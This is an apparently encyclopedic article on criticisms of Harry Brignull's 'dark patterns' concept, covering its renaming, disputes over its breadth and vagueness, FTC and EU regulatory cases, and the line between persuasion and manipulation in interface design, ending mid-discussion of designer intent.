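# Criticisms of Harry Brignull's concept of dark patterns, and his responses

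## What Brignull meant by "dark patterns"

A dark pattern is a user interface that tricks or pushes people into doing something they did not intend, such as buying travel insurance they never asked for or staying in a subscription they wanted to leave. Harry Brignull, a British user-experience designer, coined the term in 2010. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and Colorado have since written it into legislation, and researchers in computing, law and psychology study it. Critics object to the concept's name and breadth, to its reliance on guesses about what designers intended, and to claims that went beyond the evidence. Brignull has answered few of these critics directly and has mostly responded by rewording the concept.

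According to Deceptive Patterns' *Dr Harry Brignull*, the biography on his own site, Brignull has a PhD in cognitive science and has spent more than twenty years in user experience, the design of how people use websites and apps. He has worked for Spotify, the publisher Pearson, the Telegraph newspaper and the British tax authority. He also works as an expert witness in lawsuits over the designs he campaigns against. Deceptive Patterns' *Epilogue* lists two of these cases: one against the weight-loss app Noom, which settled for $56 million, and one that the US consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), brought against Publishers Clearing House, which settled for $18.5 million. He offers expert-witness and consulting services on a website called Testimonium, which is also the name of the company that published his 2023 book. His definitions may still be good ones, but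 he has a financial interest in courts and regulators taking the concept seriously, and a stake in how broadly it is defined.

### The site and two of its types

The term began as material for a twenty-minute conference talk that Brignull was preparing in May 2010, as he recalls in *Deceptive Patterns* (2023). Designers already used "design patterns" to mean reusable solutions to common problems, such as the sign-in box with its two fields, button and "forgotten password" link. They used "antipatterns" to mean common mistakes in solving those problems. Neither term described a design that worked well for the business but harmed the user.

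Brignull (2010) introduced the term that July in a blog post, *Dark Patterns*, which asked other designers for examples and offered a few. Budget airlines added insurance to customers' baskets, Facebook made it hard to move material out of public view, and mailing lists required a long-forgotten password to unsubscribe. He also gave an offline example, in which supermarkets sell goods in bundles of different sizes so that shoppers cannot compare prices. He wanted tricks that "above-board" products use, and left out "outright scams", which he thought were clumsy and easy to spot.

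The website, Dark Patterns (darkpatterns.org), followed that summer. In *Dark Patterns*, a 2011 article for the web-design magazine A List Apart, Brignull wrote that the site's goal was "naming and shaming" deceptive interfaces and the companies that use them. Its front page carried the slogan "Embarrass organisations into stopping the use of Dark Patterns". The site began as a wiki that anyone with a screenshot could contribute to, but vandals forced him to close it to outside editing.

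Sometimes the embarrassment worked. A contributor complained that people who tried to buy a single audiobook from Audible ended up with a monthly membership, and within days the company replied on the wiki that it had reworded its offers. But Brignull now calls his early hopes "a little naive". He writes that naming and shaming failed and that things have become a lot worse since. The site today pairs each type with the laws it may break and the fines that companies have paid, so that designers can show their bosses a list of penalties, in what Deceptive Patterns calls "the language of risk and balance sheets". The definition therefore matters more than it did in the original campaign, because a loose label that is good enough to embarrass a company is much less useful for suing one.

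*Listening to the Voices* (2024), a paper on the ethics of conversational interfaces, counts twelve types in the first list of dark patterns. They included trick questions, hidden costs, and bait and switch.

In "sneak into basket", a site adds an extra item to a shopper's purchase, often through a box that the shopper must notice and untick. Dark Patterns' *Sneak into Basket* shows a screen from the travel agent Travelocity, captured in July 2010. After choosing a trip, customers reached a cluttered review page that included a question about travel insurance, with "yes" already selected. Anyone who continued without noticing it paid $19.95. To undo the purchase, they had to notice the charge, find a phone number, reach the right department and wait on hold. The contributors reckoned that the price was just too low for most people to bother.

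A second screen on the same page comes from Comet, a British electrical retailer, which used a pre-ticked box to add a case to an iPad order and then highlighted the extra item on its basket page. The contributors called this "slightly more ethical" but listed it because some customers would still pay without realising, though they did not measure how many. They also considered some entries worse than others, and Brignull's 2011 article includes a diagram of a continuum from honest interfaces to dark patterns.

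The "roach motel", which takes its name from a cockroach trap, makes it easy to get into a situation and hard to get out. Dark Patterns' *Roach Motel* follows one reader who tried to cancel the print edition of *Wired* in Britain in December 2010:

1. The reader searched the magazine's site for "unsubscribe" and got no results.
2. The magazine menu had a link to subscribe and none to cancel.
3. Small type at the foot of the subscription form promised that "you can cancel at any time", without explaining how.
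4. "Contact us" led to "Manage your subscription", and from there to a status page where the only choice was to renew.
5. The reader gave up on the site and wrote an email.

In a starker case from the same page, the gym chain LA Fitness let people join online in a few minutes but made them cancel by post.

Deceptive Patterns keeps both types under plainer names. Roach Motel is now *Hard to cancel*. Its example is the *New York Times*, where signing up took seconds but cancelling, in one test, took about eight minutes of conversation with a customer-service agent. *Sneaking* combines Sneak into Basket with hidden costs and bait and switch. Its main example is Sports Direct, a British retailer that in 2015 was slipping a £1 magazine into customers' baskets.

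### Nudges and sludge

Behavioural economists use the term "choice architecture" for the way options are presented to a person who must choose, including their order, their wording and which of them is already ticked. Every checkout page has a choice architecture, whether or not anyone gave it much thought. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the word "nudge" for a change in choice architecture that steers people without removing any options or changing prices much. People can still "go their own way", a phrase from their definition that appears in slides by the design researcher Colin Gray, hosted by the Dutch consumer authority ACM. The usual example is a pension scheme that enrols employees by default. Most stay in through inertia, but anyone can leave.

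Brignull describes another example. In 2013 the British government tested eight versions of the page that drivers saw after renewing their vehicle tax, on more than a million visitors. Of those who saw the standard page, 2.3 percent registered as organ donors, compared with 3.2 percent of those who saw a version asking whether they would have a transplant if they needed one. Brignull regards this as honest persuasion, but adds that the same appeal would be deceptive if it were based on lies.

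Sludge is friction that makes it hard for people to do what they want, and the *Wired* cancellation is a clear example. In "A primer on design industry terminology", a chapter of his book *Deceptive Patterns*, Brignull lists "sludge" among the terms other groups use for broadly the same subject as his, along with "dark nudge" and the British competition authority's "harmful online choice architecture". The overlap is awkward for him because Travelocity's pre-selected "yes" relies on the same inertia as the pension default, so the mechanism alone cannot distinguish a dark pattern from a nudge.

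### How the definition changed

Brignull has reworded his definition several times, and some versions survive in other people's quotations. Smashing Magazine's *Dark Patterns And Other Design No-Nos For Mobile* (2018) quotes one from the middle of the period. Sandhaus's slides for *Bright Patterns*, a talk on ethical interface design, quote the broader wording that followed. The newest label appears in Deceptive Patterns' *About us*.

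| Period | Brignull's wording | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | "crafted with great attention to detail" to trick users into things they wouldn't otherwise have done | Brignull |
| 2010 to 2013 | "not mistakes" but "carefully crafted"; they "do not have the user's interests in mind" | Dark Patterns |
| 2018 | "tricks used in websites and apps" to get people into purchases or sign-ups they never intended | Smashing Magazine |
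| Later site wording | tricks that "make you do things that you didn't mean to" | Sandhaus |
| Newest label | "manipulative, deceptive and coercive patterns", or "deceptive patterns" for short | Deceptive Patterns |

Brignull kept the word "trick" in his definitions almost to the end, but he dropped most of what surrounded it in 2010, including the careful crafting, the knowledge of psychology, the contrast with mistakes, and the remark about whose interests the design serves. Those phrases describe the designer and tie the category to what the designer intended, whereas the later wording describes a user who ended up doing something they had not meant to do. A confusing form that somebody put together in a hurry would not count as a dark pattern under the 2010 definition, but it might well count under the later one.

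The definition's scope also changed. "Websites and apps" excludes the supermarket bundles in the first blog post, while "coercive" covers designs that don't trick anyone, since people can usually tell when they have no choice. Brignull concedes in his book that the 2010 definition is "now a little out of date", then immediately discusses the name.

### The objection to the name

"Dark" had a moral meaning from the beginning. The 2010 post refers to "the dark side of design", and its subtitle mentions "dirty tricks". Some designers came to dislike the term because it links darkness with wrongdoing, as the culture already often does, and this affects how people talk about race. Jeremy Keith, a web designer, made this argument in a short blog post, *Deceptive dark patterns*. He thought it was too late to replace the phrase overnight, so he proposed writing "deceptive dark patterns" for a while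 and then dropping "dark". He was sure that Brignull would choose a different phrase if he were coining it today.

Organisations made the same complaint. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, told the FTC in May 2021 that it would use "manipulative design", partly to avoid linking light and dark to moral judgments. The CCIA represents companies whose interfaces are under scrutiny, and it also complained that the term was vague, so inclusive language was probably not its only motive. The World Wide Web Foundation, which had no such stake, renamed its own project on the subject. Gupta and Iglesias explained in *Deceptive Design* (October 2021) that the old title reinforced a framing in which "dark" is bad and "light" is good. The diversity council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main learned society in computing,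 added "dark patterns" to ACM's list of terms to avoid in professional writing and presentations. ACM describes the list as part of an effort against exclusionary language.

Brignull accepted this criticism and renamed the site deceptive.design. An earlier version of Deceptive Patterns' *About us* credits the advice to Kaushalya Gupta and the foundation's Tech Policy Design Lab. He wrote in the terminology chapter that "dark pattern" is a term "we should aim to phase out", and in his book he keeps it only for laws, quotations and research papers that use it. Keith had guessed roughly right about him. Brignull writes that if he had known how popular the phrase would become, he would have "taken a bit more care with the name".

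Brignull admits that the new name has a drawback. "Deceptive" has a narrow technical meaning under the US federal act that gives the FTC its powers, and several of his types fall outside that meaning. His own examples are nagging, forced action (such as making people register before they can buy) and confirmshaming, where the button for refusing an offer reads something like "No thanks, I want to be unhealthy". He thinks "manipulative" describes these better. With lawyers he uses "deceptive or manipulative pattern", which he finds "a bit of a mouthful", and elsewhere he uses "deceptive pattern" to cover both. The LA Fitness membership form, one of his founding examples, obstructed people without misleading them about the rule, since it stated clearly that members had to cancel by post.

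Many researchers have kept the old term for this reason. *Integrating Dark Pattern Taxonomies* (2024) accepts that the worry about race is legitimate but argues that "deceptive" covers only part of what these designs do, since they also manipulate, coerce and exploit. *Hell is Paved with Good Intentions* (2024) reports a different defence, that "dark" refers to hidden consequences and not to evil. That may be a fair reading of how researchers use the word now, but it does not fit the word's origin in the "dirty tricks" of 2010. The same paper reports a complaint that "deceptive design" loses the link to design patterns. This is true of the site's new address, but Brignull's preferred term, "deceptive pattern", keeps the link.

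Brignull does not expect the argument over the term to end soon. EU law now defines "dark pattern", so lawyers there will keep using it "despite its shortcomings", as he writes in his chapter. He advises everyone else to describe the specific design they mean and accept that the terminology will keep changing.

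## The objection that the category is vague and too broad

Changing the name did not settle which designs belong under it. Critics object that "dark pattern" has no agreed meaning, so people who use the term may be talking about different things. Separately, they object that it covers too much, because it includes designs that harm nobody as well as conduct that consumer law already forbids. Researchers who support the concept have done the most to document the disagreement over its meaning. The complaint about breadth comes mainly from lawyers, think tanks and trade bodies that oppose new regulation.

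### Nineteen definitions

Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, found 19 definitions of dark patterns in twenty academic papers, a US bill, a Californian law, and reports by the French data-protection authority and the Norwegian Consumer Council. The definitions drew on four elements: the character of the interface, its effect on users, the designer's role, and the resulting benefit or harm. Ten definitions left out benefit and harm, nine left out the character of the interface, eight left out the designer's role, and four left out the effect on users. The other 15 named 13 different effects between them, from tricking users to undermining their autonomy.

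Some authors also listed types of dark patterns that do not fit their own definitions. Brignull defined dark patterns as tricks, but his list includes confirmshaming. Users can see what the company is doing, so it is hard to say what the trick is. Gray and colleagues had the same problem in 2018, when they defined dark patterns as "deceptive functionality" but included nagging, which interrupts people without deceiving them.

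The review is a little unfair to Brignull because it dates a later wording of his definition to 2010. Its comparison therefore shows him as having no view about designers, although his original definition included one.

The three researchers described six attributes that a dark pattern may have, rather than adding a twentieth definition. Five came from a 2019 study of shopping websites that Mathur wrote with six colleagues, and the 2021 review added the sixth, disparate treatment. Mathur presented all six at an FTC workshop in April 2021. Some of the examples below come from *FTC Holds Workshop on "Dark Patterns" and Seeks Public Comments*, an account of the workshop by two lawyers, Gordon and Rothermel (2021).

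| Attribute | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | Some options take more effort than others | A cookie notice shows "accept" at once and hides "deny" several screens away |
| Covert | Users cannot see how the design influences them | A shop lists a poor-value option only to make another one look better |
| Deceptive | The design creates a false belief, through a false statement, a misleading one or an omission | A timer counts down to a deadline that does not exist |
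| Information hiding | Necessary information is obscure or arrives late | A fee appears just before payment |
| Restrictive | The design removes options that users should have | People must accept marketing emails to open an account |
| Disparate treatment | One group of users gets worse treatment than another | Players who pay can skip challenges in a game, and the rest cannot |

Brignull's twelve original types share no single attribute. Confirmshaming is asymmetric, for instance, while hidden costs mainly hide information. According to Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, the types do all change the choice architecture, by altering either the options or what people know about them. But nudges do that too, so this shared feature cannot define the category. The researchers admit that any more specific description, which they consider "essential for any actionable definition", divides the literature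 again.

They do not think this discredits the concept. They compare it to privacy, which the legal scholar Daniel Solove described as a family of related ideas that resemble one another without sharing a common core. They recommend stating what is wrong with each design, such as the money it costs people, instead of looking for a unified definition. This seems right for research, since the word "privacy" is still useful even though it covers problems as different as a nosy neighbour and a data breach. The approach is less helpful to a company that needs to know whether its cookie notice is legal.

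The FTC's page for its workshop, *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light* (2021), applies the term to interfaces that "intentionally or unintentionally" obscure, subvert or impair people's choices. Daniel Kaufman and Randy Shaheen, lawyers who advise companies, objected in an article excerpted by Publicnow (2022) that the workshop's definition took in "virtually anything that manipulated or swayed consumer choice". They added that the FTC had not explained when such behaviour becomes unlawful.

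### Harmless designs and illegal ones

Justin (Gus) Hurwitz made the fullest case against the concept's breadth. He was then a law professor at the University of Nebraska and also worked for the International Center for Law & Economics, a free-market think tank. He testified about dark patterns to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in January 2020. Hurwitz (2020), in *Designing a Pattern, Darkly*, expanded that testimony into an argument that runs roughly as follows:

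1. All design influences behaviour, sometimes deliberately and sometimes not, so influence alone is no reason for suspicion.
2. Design is complicated and its effects are hard to predict. A given choice may harm users, help them, or do some of each.
3. Rules against "dark" designs would therefore make all design harder, which would hurt consumers as well.
4. The worst dark patterns "almost certainly run afoul of existing consumer protection law".
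5. Regulators should use that law first and leave the rest to the market and the design profession, with Congress keeping watch.

The first premise is true, and Brignull has no need to deny it. But much of the breadth that worries Hurwitz comes from his own opening definition, "using design to prompt desired (not necessarily desirable) behavior". His examples include sweets at a supermarket checkout and office perks that keep staff at work longer. He even suggests that the congressional hearing was an example, since its format encourages soundbites and not enquiry. Brignull's definitions are narrower, because the user has to end up doing something unintended, and most people who buy a chocolate bar at the till mean to buy it. (His 2010 complaint about supermarket bundles shows that he did not always keep to this.)

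Effects are hard to predict, which is a good reason for caution about doubtful cases, such as making one button bigger than another. This matters much less for Travelocity's pre-selected insurance, because it was easy to predict that some customers would pay for it without noticing. Hurwitz also concedes that some dark patterns are outright fraud and that others may break no existing law. Under his argument, consumers' only protection against the latter would be competition, self-regulation and better technology.

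The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a free-market research centre at Utah State University, proposed a narrower definition to the FTC in 2021. Its *"Bringing Dark Patterns to Light" FTC Workshop Public Comment* pointed out that some researchers define dark patterns by their effect on users and others by what designers knew or intended. It cited the DETOUR Act, a bill that died in committee in Congress, as an example of loose drafting. The bill would have required informed consent for behavioural experiments on users. The Center thought this would outlaw ordinary A/B tests, in which a company shows different users different versions of a page and compares what they do.

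The Center's solution was to borrow from the law of deception and fraud. Under its proposal, a practice is a dark pattern only if it meets three conditions:

1. Somebody designed it to create a false impression or conceal material facts, with the intention of misleading a consumer.
2. It misleads a reasonable consumer, or is likely to.
3. It benefits a bad actor at the consumer's expense, meaning that it furthered the intended fraud and the bad actor obtained something of value.

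The Center notes that this definition excludes nagging. It also excludes truthful messages about low stock, as well as emotional wording or cute design that other researchers had criticised. Most of the practices it covers are already illegal, so the Center asked the FTC for more research and warned it against reading the term broadly.

The definition also excludes practices that the Center meant to include. The Center names difficulty in cancelling as one of three practices that "best fit" its proposal, along with sneaking items into baskets and hiding costs. But a company can make cancelling very difficult without creating a false impression, as LA Fitness did. US law is broader than the Center's version of it, because the FTC Act forbids unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, and a practice can be unfair without deceiving anyone.

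### What the FTC's cases turned on

In January 2023 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington technology-policy think tank whose funders include technology companies, applied the argument from existing law to three settlements that the FTC had announced in the previous year. In *The FTC's Efforts to Label Practices "Dark Patterns"*, it argued that each settlement was based on something other than a dark pattern.

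| Company | Payment | What the FTC drew attention to | The violation, according to ITIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Karma, a personal-finance service | $3 million | A/B tests that showed which offers drew more responses | Telling people falsely that they were "pre-approved" for credit |
| Vonage, an internet phone company | $100 million | Customers "trapped by illegal dark patterns" | Charging without informed consent, poor disclosure of cancellation fees, and needlessly difficult cancellation |
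| Epic Games, maker of *Fortnite* | $245 million | A "confusing button configuration" that led to accidental purchases | Charging without express consent, and penalising some players who disputed charges |

The Credit Karma and Epic cases fell under the FTC Act, and the Vonage case under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires online sellers of subscriptions to disclose their terms, obtain consent and provide a simple way to cancel. ITIF concluded that the FTC was using a "vague and subjective" label to make ordinary design and testing look sinister. It warned that businesses would be penalized for failing to guess what regulators might dislike.

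ITIF is right about Credit Karma. A false claim of pre-approval would have been just as illegal in a letter, and testing it on customers did not make it false. ITIF's reading of the other two cases is less convincing. It writes that digital design had "nothing to do" with Vonage's violations, but then lists a cancellation process that was harder than it needed to be, which is a matter of design. In Epic's case, the statute required consent to each charge. A player who presses the wrong button because the layout is confusing has not consented, so the layout helps to show that Epic broke the law.

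The FTC's 2023 case against Amazon over Prime subscriptions raised the same question on a larger scale. Among other things, the FTC objected to a bright orange button for joining Prime beside a plain blue link for declining, and to the small print giving the renewal price. *Examining the FTC's Hostility to Common Design Practices*, a post on the blog Project DISCO, defended these as normal retailing. The blog is run by the CCIA, the trade body that had also objected to the word "dark", and Amazon is a CCIA member. The post pointed to similar sign-up buttons at Walmart and Instacart, and compared them to shops putting preferred products on the best shelves. It also said the FTC had not explained which design choices would be safe if its definition stood.

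Amazon settled with the FTC in September 2025 for $2.5 billion. The FTC had sued under the FTC Act and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, neither of which mentions dark patterns. This supports Hurwitz's claim that existing law can be used against the worst cases. But the settlement required Amazon to give customers a clear button for declining Prime, so interface design was part of the remedy. The settlement did not establish whether a bright button beside a faint link is unlawful in itself, and Project DISCO's question about safe designs still has no general answer.

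These cases show that "dark pattern" is not a legal test, but the concept can still be useful. "White-collar crime" is not an offence either, and prosecutors charge people with fraud or embezzlement instead, but the phrase helps people to study and discuss a group of related offences. The Center for Growth and Opportunity itself calls "dark pattern" a "useful shorthand" for abusive conduct online. The FTC's policy on subscriptions that continue until the customer cancels cites dozens of earlier cases over hidden disclosures and burdensome cancellation. The law firm Kelley Drye also applies the term to these cases, describing them as a long record of pursuing dark patterns "by whatever name".

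The breadth of the term becomes a serious problem when lawmakers or regulators ban "dark patterns" as such, as some campaigners want. The American Civil Liberties Union (2026) asked the FTC to define and explicitly ban dark patterns in a new rule on consent and cancellation, because it thinks this would make the rule easier to enforce. That could be true, but only if the definition is much tighter than the ones researchers use.

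### Brignull's replies

Brignull has not replied directly to Hurwitz, the Center or ITIF, but he seems to agree with them on the legal point. He spoke at the April 2021 workshop. According to comments the CCIA later sent to the FTC, he said there that "dark pattern" had been useful for marketing and raising awareness but would be "vague and sloppy" as a legal term or standard. The CCIA was arguing against broad regulation and had an interest in quoting him, but its report is plausible. Gordon and Rothermel write that the panellists agreed that the term worked as a general description and did not convey a legal meaning, and Brignull now uses a different phrase with lawyers.

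Brignull responds to the disorder in the classifications in his 2023 book. In the chapter *Introducing the Mathur et al. taxonomy*, he says that for his expert-witness work he prefers the taxonomy from the 2019 study of shopping sites, which he calls "practical to use and strongly evidence-based". It sorts 15 types into seven categories: sneaking, urgency, misdirection, social proof, scarcity, obstruction and forced action. He warns that a taxonomy is useful so long as people remember that "the map is not the territory". He describes several exploitative strategies of his own earlier in the book but declines to make them into a new taxonomy, because real designs usually combine more than one. He compares the companies to characters in a kung fu film who grab whatever is nearby, such as an umbrella or a mop, and keep it if it works.

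This is a sensible answer to anyone who expects a complete list, but it does not help decide which designs are deceptive, because a taxonomy sorts designs that somebody has already judged to be so. The version that Brignull's chapter reproduces makes the difficulty worse in places. It describes a low-stock message as "indicating to users that limited quantities of a product are available", with no requirement that the message be false. Read literally, this definition includes a shop's truthful announcement that it has two pairs of boots left. Adding that the message must be false would have avoided this, which is the kind of overreach that the Center complained about.

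Brignull's website offers a better reply, though he does not present it as one. Where the critics treat existing law as a reason to narrow or drop the term, Brignull uses the term as an index to that law. According to Deceptive Patterns, three experts in law and regulation, Mark Leiser, Cristiana Santos and Kosha Doshi, joined the site to do this work. A company's lawyer can then argue about the statute and ignore the label. However, the book's promise to show readers the laws that each "pattern breaks" goes too far, because only a particular design can break a law. A countdown timer, for example, may break one depending on whether its deadline is real.

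### Disloyal design and the EU's blacklist

Some legal scholars want to repair the concept so that courts can use it. In *Dark Patterns as Disloyal Design*, Gunawan, Hartzog and colleagues (2025) find three faults in how law and policy treat dark patterns. Cases have no clear value to build on. The definitions focus on individuals and single choices, so they miss small harms that add up across millions of people. The law also has no workable threshold for deciding when a design becomes wrongful.

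Gunawan and colleagues propose replacing "dark" with "disloyal". They argue that the wrong is self-dealing, in which a company uses its control over the design to benefit itself at the expense of people who are vulnerable to it. The law already forbids wrongful self-dealing in other settings, so judges would be working with a familiar idea. The proposal explains why the LA Fitness form seems objectionable even though it deceived nobody. But ordinary sellers are allowed to look after their own interests, and a shop that displays its most profitable brand at eye level is not usually betraying anyone. Courts would therefore still have to decide when self-dealing is wrongful. Brignull's site includes the paper in its reading list with a one-sentence summary, but he has not published a response.

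The European Union is trying a different solution, which combines a general ban with a list. On 11 November, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. The Commission disagrees that existing law is enough. A review of EU consumer law found its general principles sound but identified "gaps and legal uncertainties". *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission expects the new measures to prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year.

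Article 10 of the proposal would forbid traders to design or run online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), similar wording already exists in the Digital Services Act, but that law applies only to online platforms and leaves out practices covered by consumer and privacy law. The new article would apply to every trader with an online interface. An annex would list specific designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could extend the list without new legislation.

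A leaked draft had ten designs on the list, including fake notifications and free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). The proposal would also ban false claims that a product has almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). Because that ban is limited to false claims, it would not cover the honest bootseller, whom the taxonomy in Brignull's book does cover.

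Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, including Santos from Brignull's team, gave an early assessment of the proposal in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026). They welcome the Commission's power to update the list but think it should extend to offline practices too. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, so the wording may change.

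A list of this kind answers much of the objection about vagueness, because a company can check its designs against it. The general ban is still open to the objection because it depends on what "manipulate" means, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. As worded, the ban also applies to any design that is likely to deceive or manipulate, even if the trader didn't intend it to. The Center's definition, by contrast, would excuse any company that had not set out to mislead.

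## Persuasion, manipulation and the designer's intent

The EU's proposed ban on interfaces that deceive or manipulate will only work if people can tell manipulation from persuasion, and some critics doubt that they can. Hurwitz began with the fact that all design influences behaviour. Every page puts something at the top, and most forms have a button that stands out. If everything on a screen pushes people one way or another, it is hard to see what principle distinguishes dark patterns from other design.

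There is usually no neutral version of a design to compare it with. Caragay, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Dark Patterns* that a site could not sensibly give all its choices equal prominence. People use some far more than others, and designers emphasise those for that reason alone.

### Brignull's answer

Designers often ask Brignull for an easy way to tell honest persuasion from exploitation. In "Drawing a line between persuasion and manipulation", chapter 12 of his 2023 book *Deceptive Patterns*, he admits that "it's all quite complicated". Outright lies are the simple case, because a false claim is deception and long-standing consumer laws forbid it almost everywhere.

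Brignull writes that most deceptive patterns rely on indirect deception, which gives users a false belief without telling them anything false. A page might leave out a relevant fact or use an ambiguous phrase. Travelocity's review page showed its insurance question openly, but a customer who missed it would wrongly assume that the total covered only the trip. Indirect deception comes in degrees, so Brignull finds its limits harder to define. Manipulation is broader still, because a design can put harsh emotional pressure on people without deceiving them.

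Brignull concludes that there is "no single line" that designers must not cross. He compares the subject to a planet where nobody should enter some territories and others carry varying levels of risk. He therefore concedes the critics' main point about the line, but not their suggestion that the clear cases are also in doubt.

Brignull bases much of this on *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) by Cass Sunstein, who helped to popularise nudges. In the passage Brignull quotes, persuasion gives people facts and reasons in a "sufficiently fair and neutral way". Warning a driver about an imminent crash changes the driver's behaviour, but nobody would call it manipulation. Brignull also takes from the paper the idea that consent can make manipulation more acceptable, as when a smoker asks for help to quit and gives permission to try anything. The paper makes a similar point about transparency,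 because a company that openly says it is trying to persuade people is less likely to be influencing them covertly.

Sunstein is stricter about transparency than this suggests. In the outline of his 2015 draft, he says that individual consent justifies manipulation but transparency does not. The two views are compatible if Brignull means only that transparency makes manipulation less bad. But a company could not cite Sunstein to argue that disclosure excuses a manipulative page.

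Brignull's chapter also omits the definition that Sunstein later proposes. Sunstein considers influence manipulative if it fails to "sufficiently engage" people's ability to stop and think, and some influences fail more badly than others. Subliminal advertising clearly fails this test, and a sign warning of deer on a remote road clearly passes. His borderline cases include redesigning a website to attract customers to the most expensive products, which is the kind of work Brignull's readers do. The word "sufficiently" leaves such cases open, which Sunstein says is appropriate.

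He does say that the ethical objection is stronger when the manipulator acts out of self-interest and when the attempt succeeds in bypassing people's deliberation. Nearly every commercial website meets the first condition, so distinguishing between them depends mostly on the second. That is difficult to check, because an A/B test can show that more people clicked a button without showing how carefully they thought about it.

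Brignull's fallback is to start from harm. If a design has bad consequences for users, an investigator can work backwards to look for the cause. He admits this is more practical for enforcers than for designers, who want to do the right thing before anyone is harmed. This approach also needs another test, since people can regret a purchase they made with all the facts.

### A timer, a stock notice and a button

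A countdown timer for a sale that never ends is easy to judge because the deadline is a lie. Brignull's advice to designers begins with "don't use false claims", and designers can apply this rule without a theory of manipulation.

A shop that has two pairs of boots left does not lie by posting a notice that says so. Sunstein thinks it is hard to complain of manipulation when somebody is "just providing the facts", but he adds in a footnote that sellers can manipulate people by drawing attention to a real feature that "appears far more important than it actually is". If the shop keeps two pairs on display and restocks every night, the notice is still true, but it hurries shoppers for no good reason. Brignull could call this indirect deception, because the shop has left out a relevant fact. However, an investigator would have to know about the restocking, which a screenshot would not show.

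Brignull's practical advice works badly for an honest shop. He tells designers to steer "well clear of anything that looks like" the patterns in his book, which include low-stock messages. A cautious designer would therefore remove a true notice that is useful to anyone who wants the product.

The button that makes people say "No thanks, I want to be unhealthy" is the hardest of the three cases because it deceives nobody. Brignull writes that a designer who uses harsh emotional manipulation to steer a choice is "coercing" the user, but that is a strong word for a rude button that people can still press. By Sunstein's definition, the button is manipulative if its wording stops people from thinking about the offer. Some users may give in to avoid feeling foolish, while others will dismiss the wording and decline. Judging the button by its harm would require evidence that people had signed up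 and regretted it. Brignull explains what kind of wrong this might be, but not how harsh the wording must be to count as one.

Caragay and colleagues try to avoid the question of manipulation. They call a design dark if it violates users' expectations and benefits the provider by disadvantaging them. People learn what to expect by using the same feature on many sites, so the researchers propose a catalogue of standard versions. In the standard shopping basket, for example, only the shopper can add items, so the iPad case that Comet added counts as dark. Overpriced extended warranties do not, because shoppers expect to be offered them and most are not much troubled by it.

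This test is more definite than anything in Brignull's chapter, but its standard depends on common practice. If enough sites word their buttons to shame people, users will come to expect it, and the test will provide weaker grounds for objecting to it.

Brignull ends his chapter by telling designers who follow his advice that they can leave the bigger picture to "the philosophers, ethicists and legislators". This is reasonable for a working designer, who can correctly decide whether to use a fake timer without a complete theory of manipulation. The timer is deceptive even though there is no sharp border between persuasion and manipulation.

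It is a weaker answer for legislators, who have to define the border in writing. Academics who replied to Sunstein disagreed about how much help they could offer. Alba and Zheng (2016), in *> 50 Shades*, wrote that philosophical and definitional difficulties made it hard to give usable policy advice. Posner (2016) was more confident, arguing in *The Law, Economics, and Psychology of Manipulation* that courts and regulators have always treated manipulation as an indirect form of fraud, in which somebody notices or anticipates another person's mistaken assumption and profits from it. This describes the Travelocity page very well but not the shaming button, because a person can give in to the button without being mistaken about the offer. So the objection fails against designs that exploit a false belief, but it is still fairly strong against designs that only apply pressure.

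### What happened when designers tried to draw the line

In *Ethical Tensions in UX Design Practice*, Sánchez Chamorro, Bongard-Blanchy and Koenig (2023) asked 22 designers and other interface professionals, in eight groups, to design a way to get a website's visitors to give their email addresses for a newsletter. Half the groups worked for a fictional human-rights charity and half for a fictional fast-fashion company. The participants sketched ideas alone, agreed on a design together and then discussed how it influenced people.

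The participants, not the researchers, brought up the word "manipulation", but they struggled to define it. They associated it with tricking people or pushing them into something they had not asked for. They tended to accept any technique that resembled ordinary advertising. "That's the beginning of manipulation, but that's just the way it is", one said.

The designers' judgments depended heavily on the client. Those working for the charity did not think it manipulative to use moving stories about real people, if the stories were true, while those working for the fashion company recognised that similar methods could manipulate. One participant said that even a "mega massive" subscribe button would not be a dark pattern if it served an organisation trying to help people. But a visitor to the charity's site would face the same button and give up the same email address as on a commercial site,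 so a good cause may justify some pressure but does not show that there is none.

The participants also wanted to avoid annoying anyone, so they preferred banners that stayed in view to pop-ups that interrupted. The researchers worried that these banners made the influence harder to notice. In the model they use, persuasion is visible and easy to resist, coercion is visible and hard to resist, and manipulation is hidden. A shaming button is visible and fairly easy to resist, so it looks like persuasion on those measures. However, the researchers also warn that appeals to emotion can work in subtle ways.

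One result is a problem for Brignull's advice that designers research the harm their work might do and then prevent it. The participants rarely thought about unintended effects until the moderator asked, and even then they saw few. They agreed that the client was responsible for the design choices, and one freelancer said it was hard to turn work down when "you need to eat". The study was small and used sketches for invented clients, so it cannot show how often this happens in real companies. It does suggest that designers need more than good intentions and a list of patterns to avoid. Sánchez Chamorro and colleagues conclude that manipulation comes from designers' circumstances as well as their intentions.

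### Whether intent matters

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with definitions that make intent part of a dark pattern. In 2010 Brignull described dark patterns as "carefully crafted" and not as mistakes. In an influential 2021 legal article, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz wrote of interfaces "whose designers knowingly confuse users". The Center for Growth and Opportunity's proposal went further by requiring an intention to mislead. Outsiders can rarely prove what a designer knew or intended from the interface alone.

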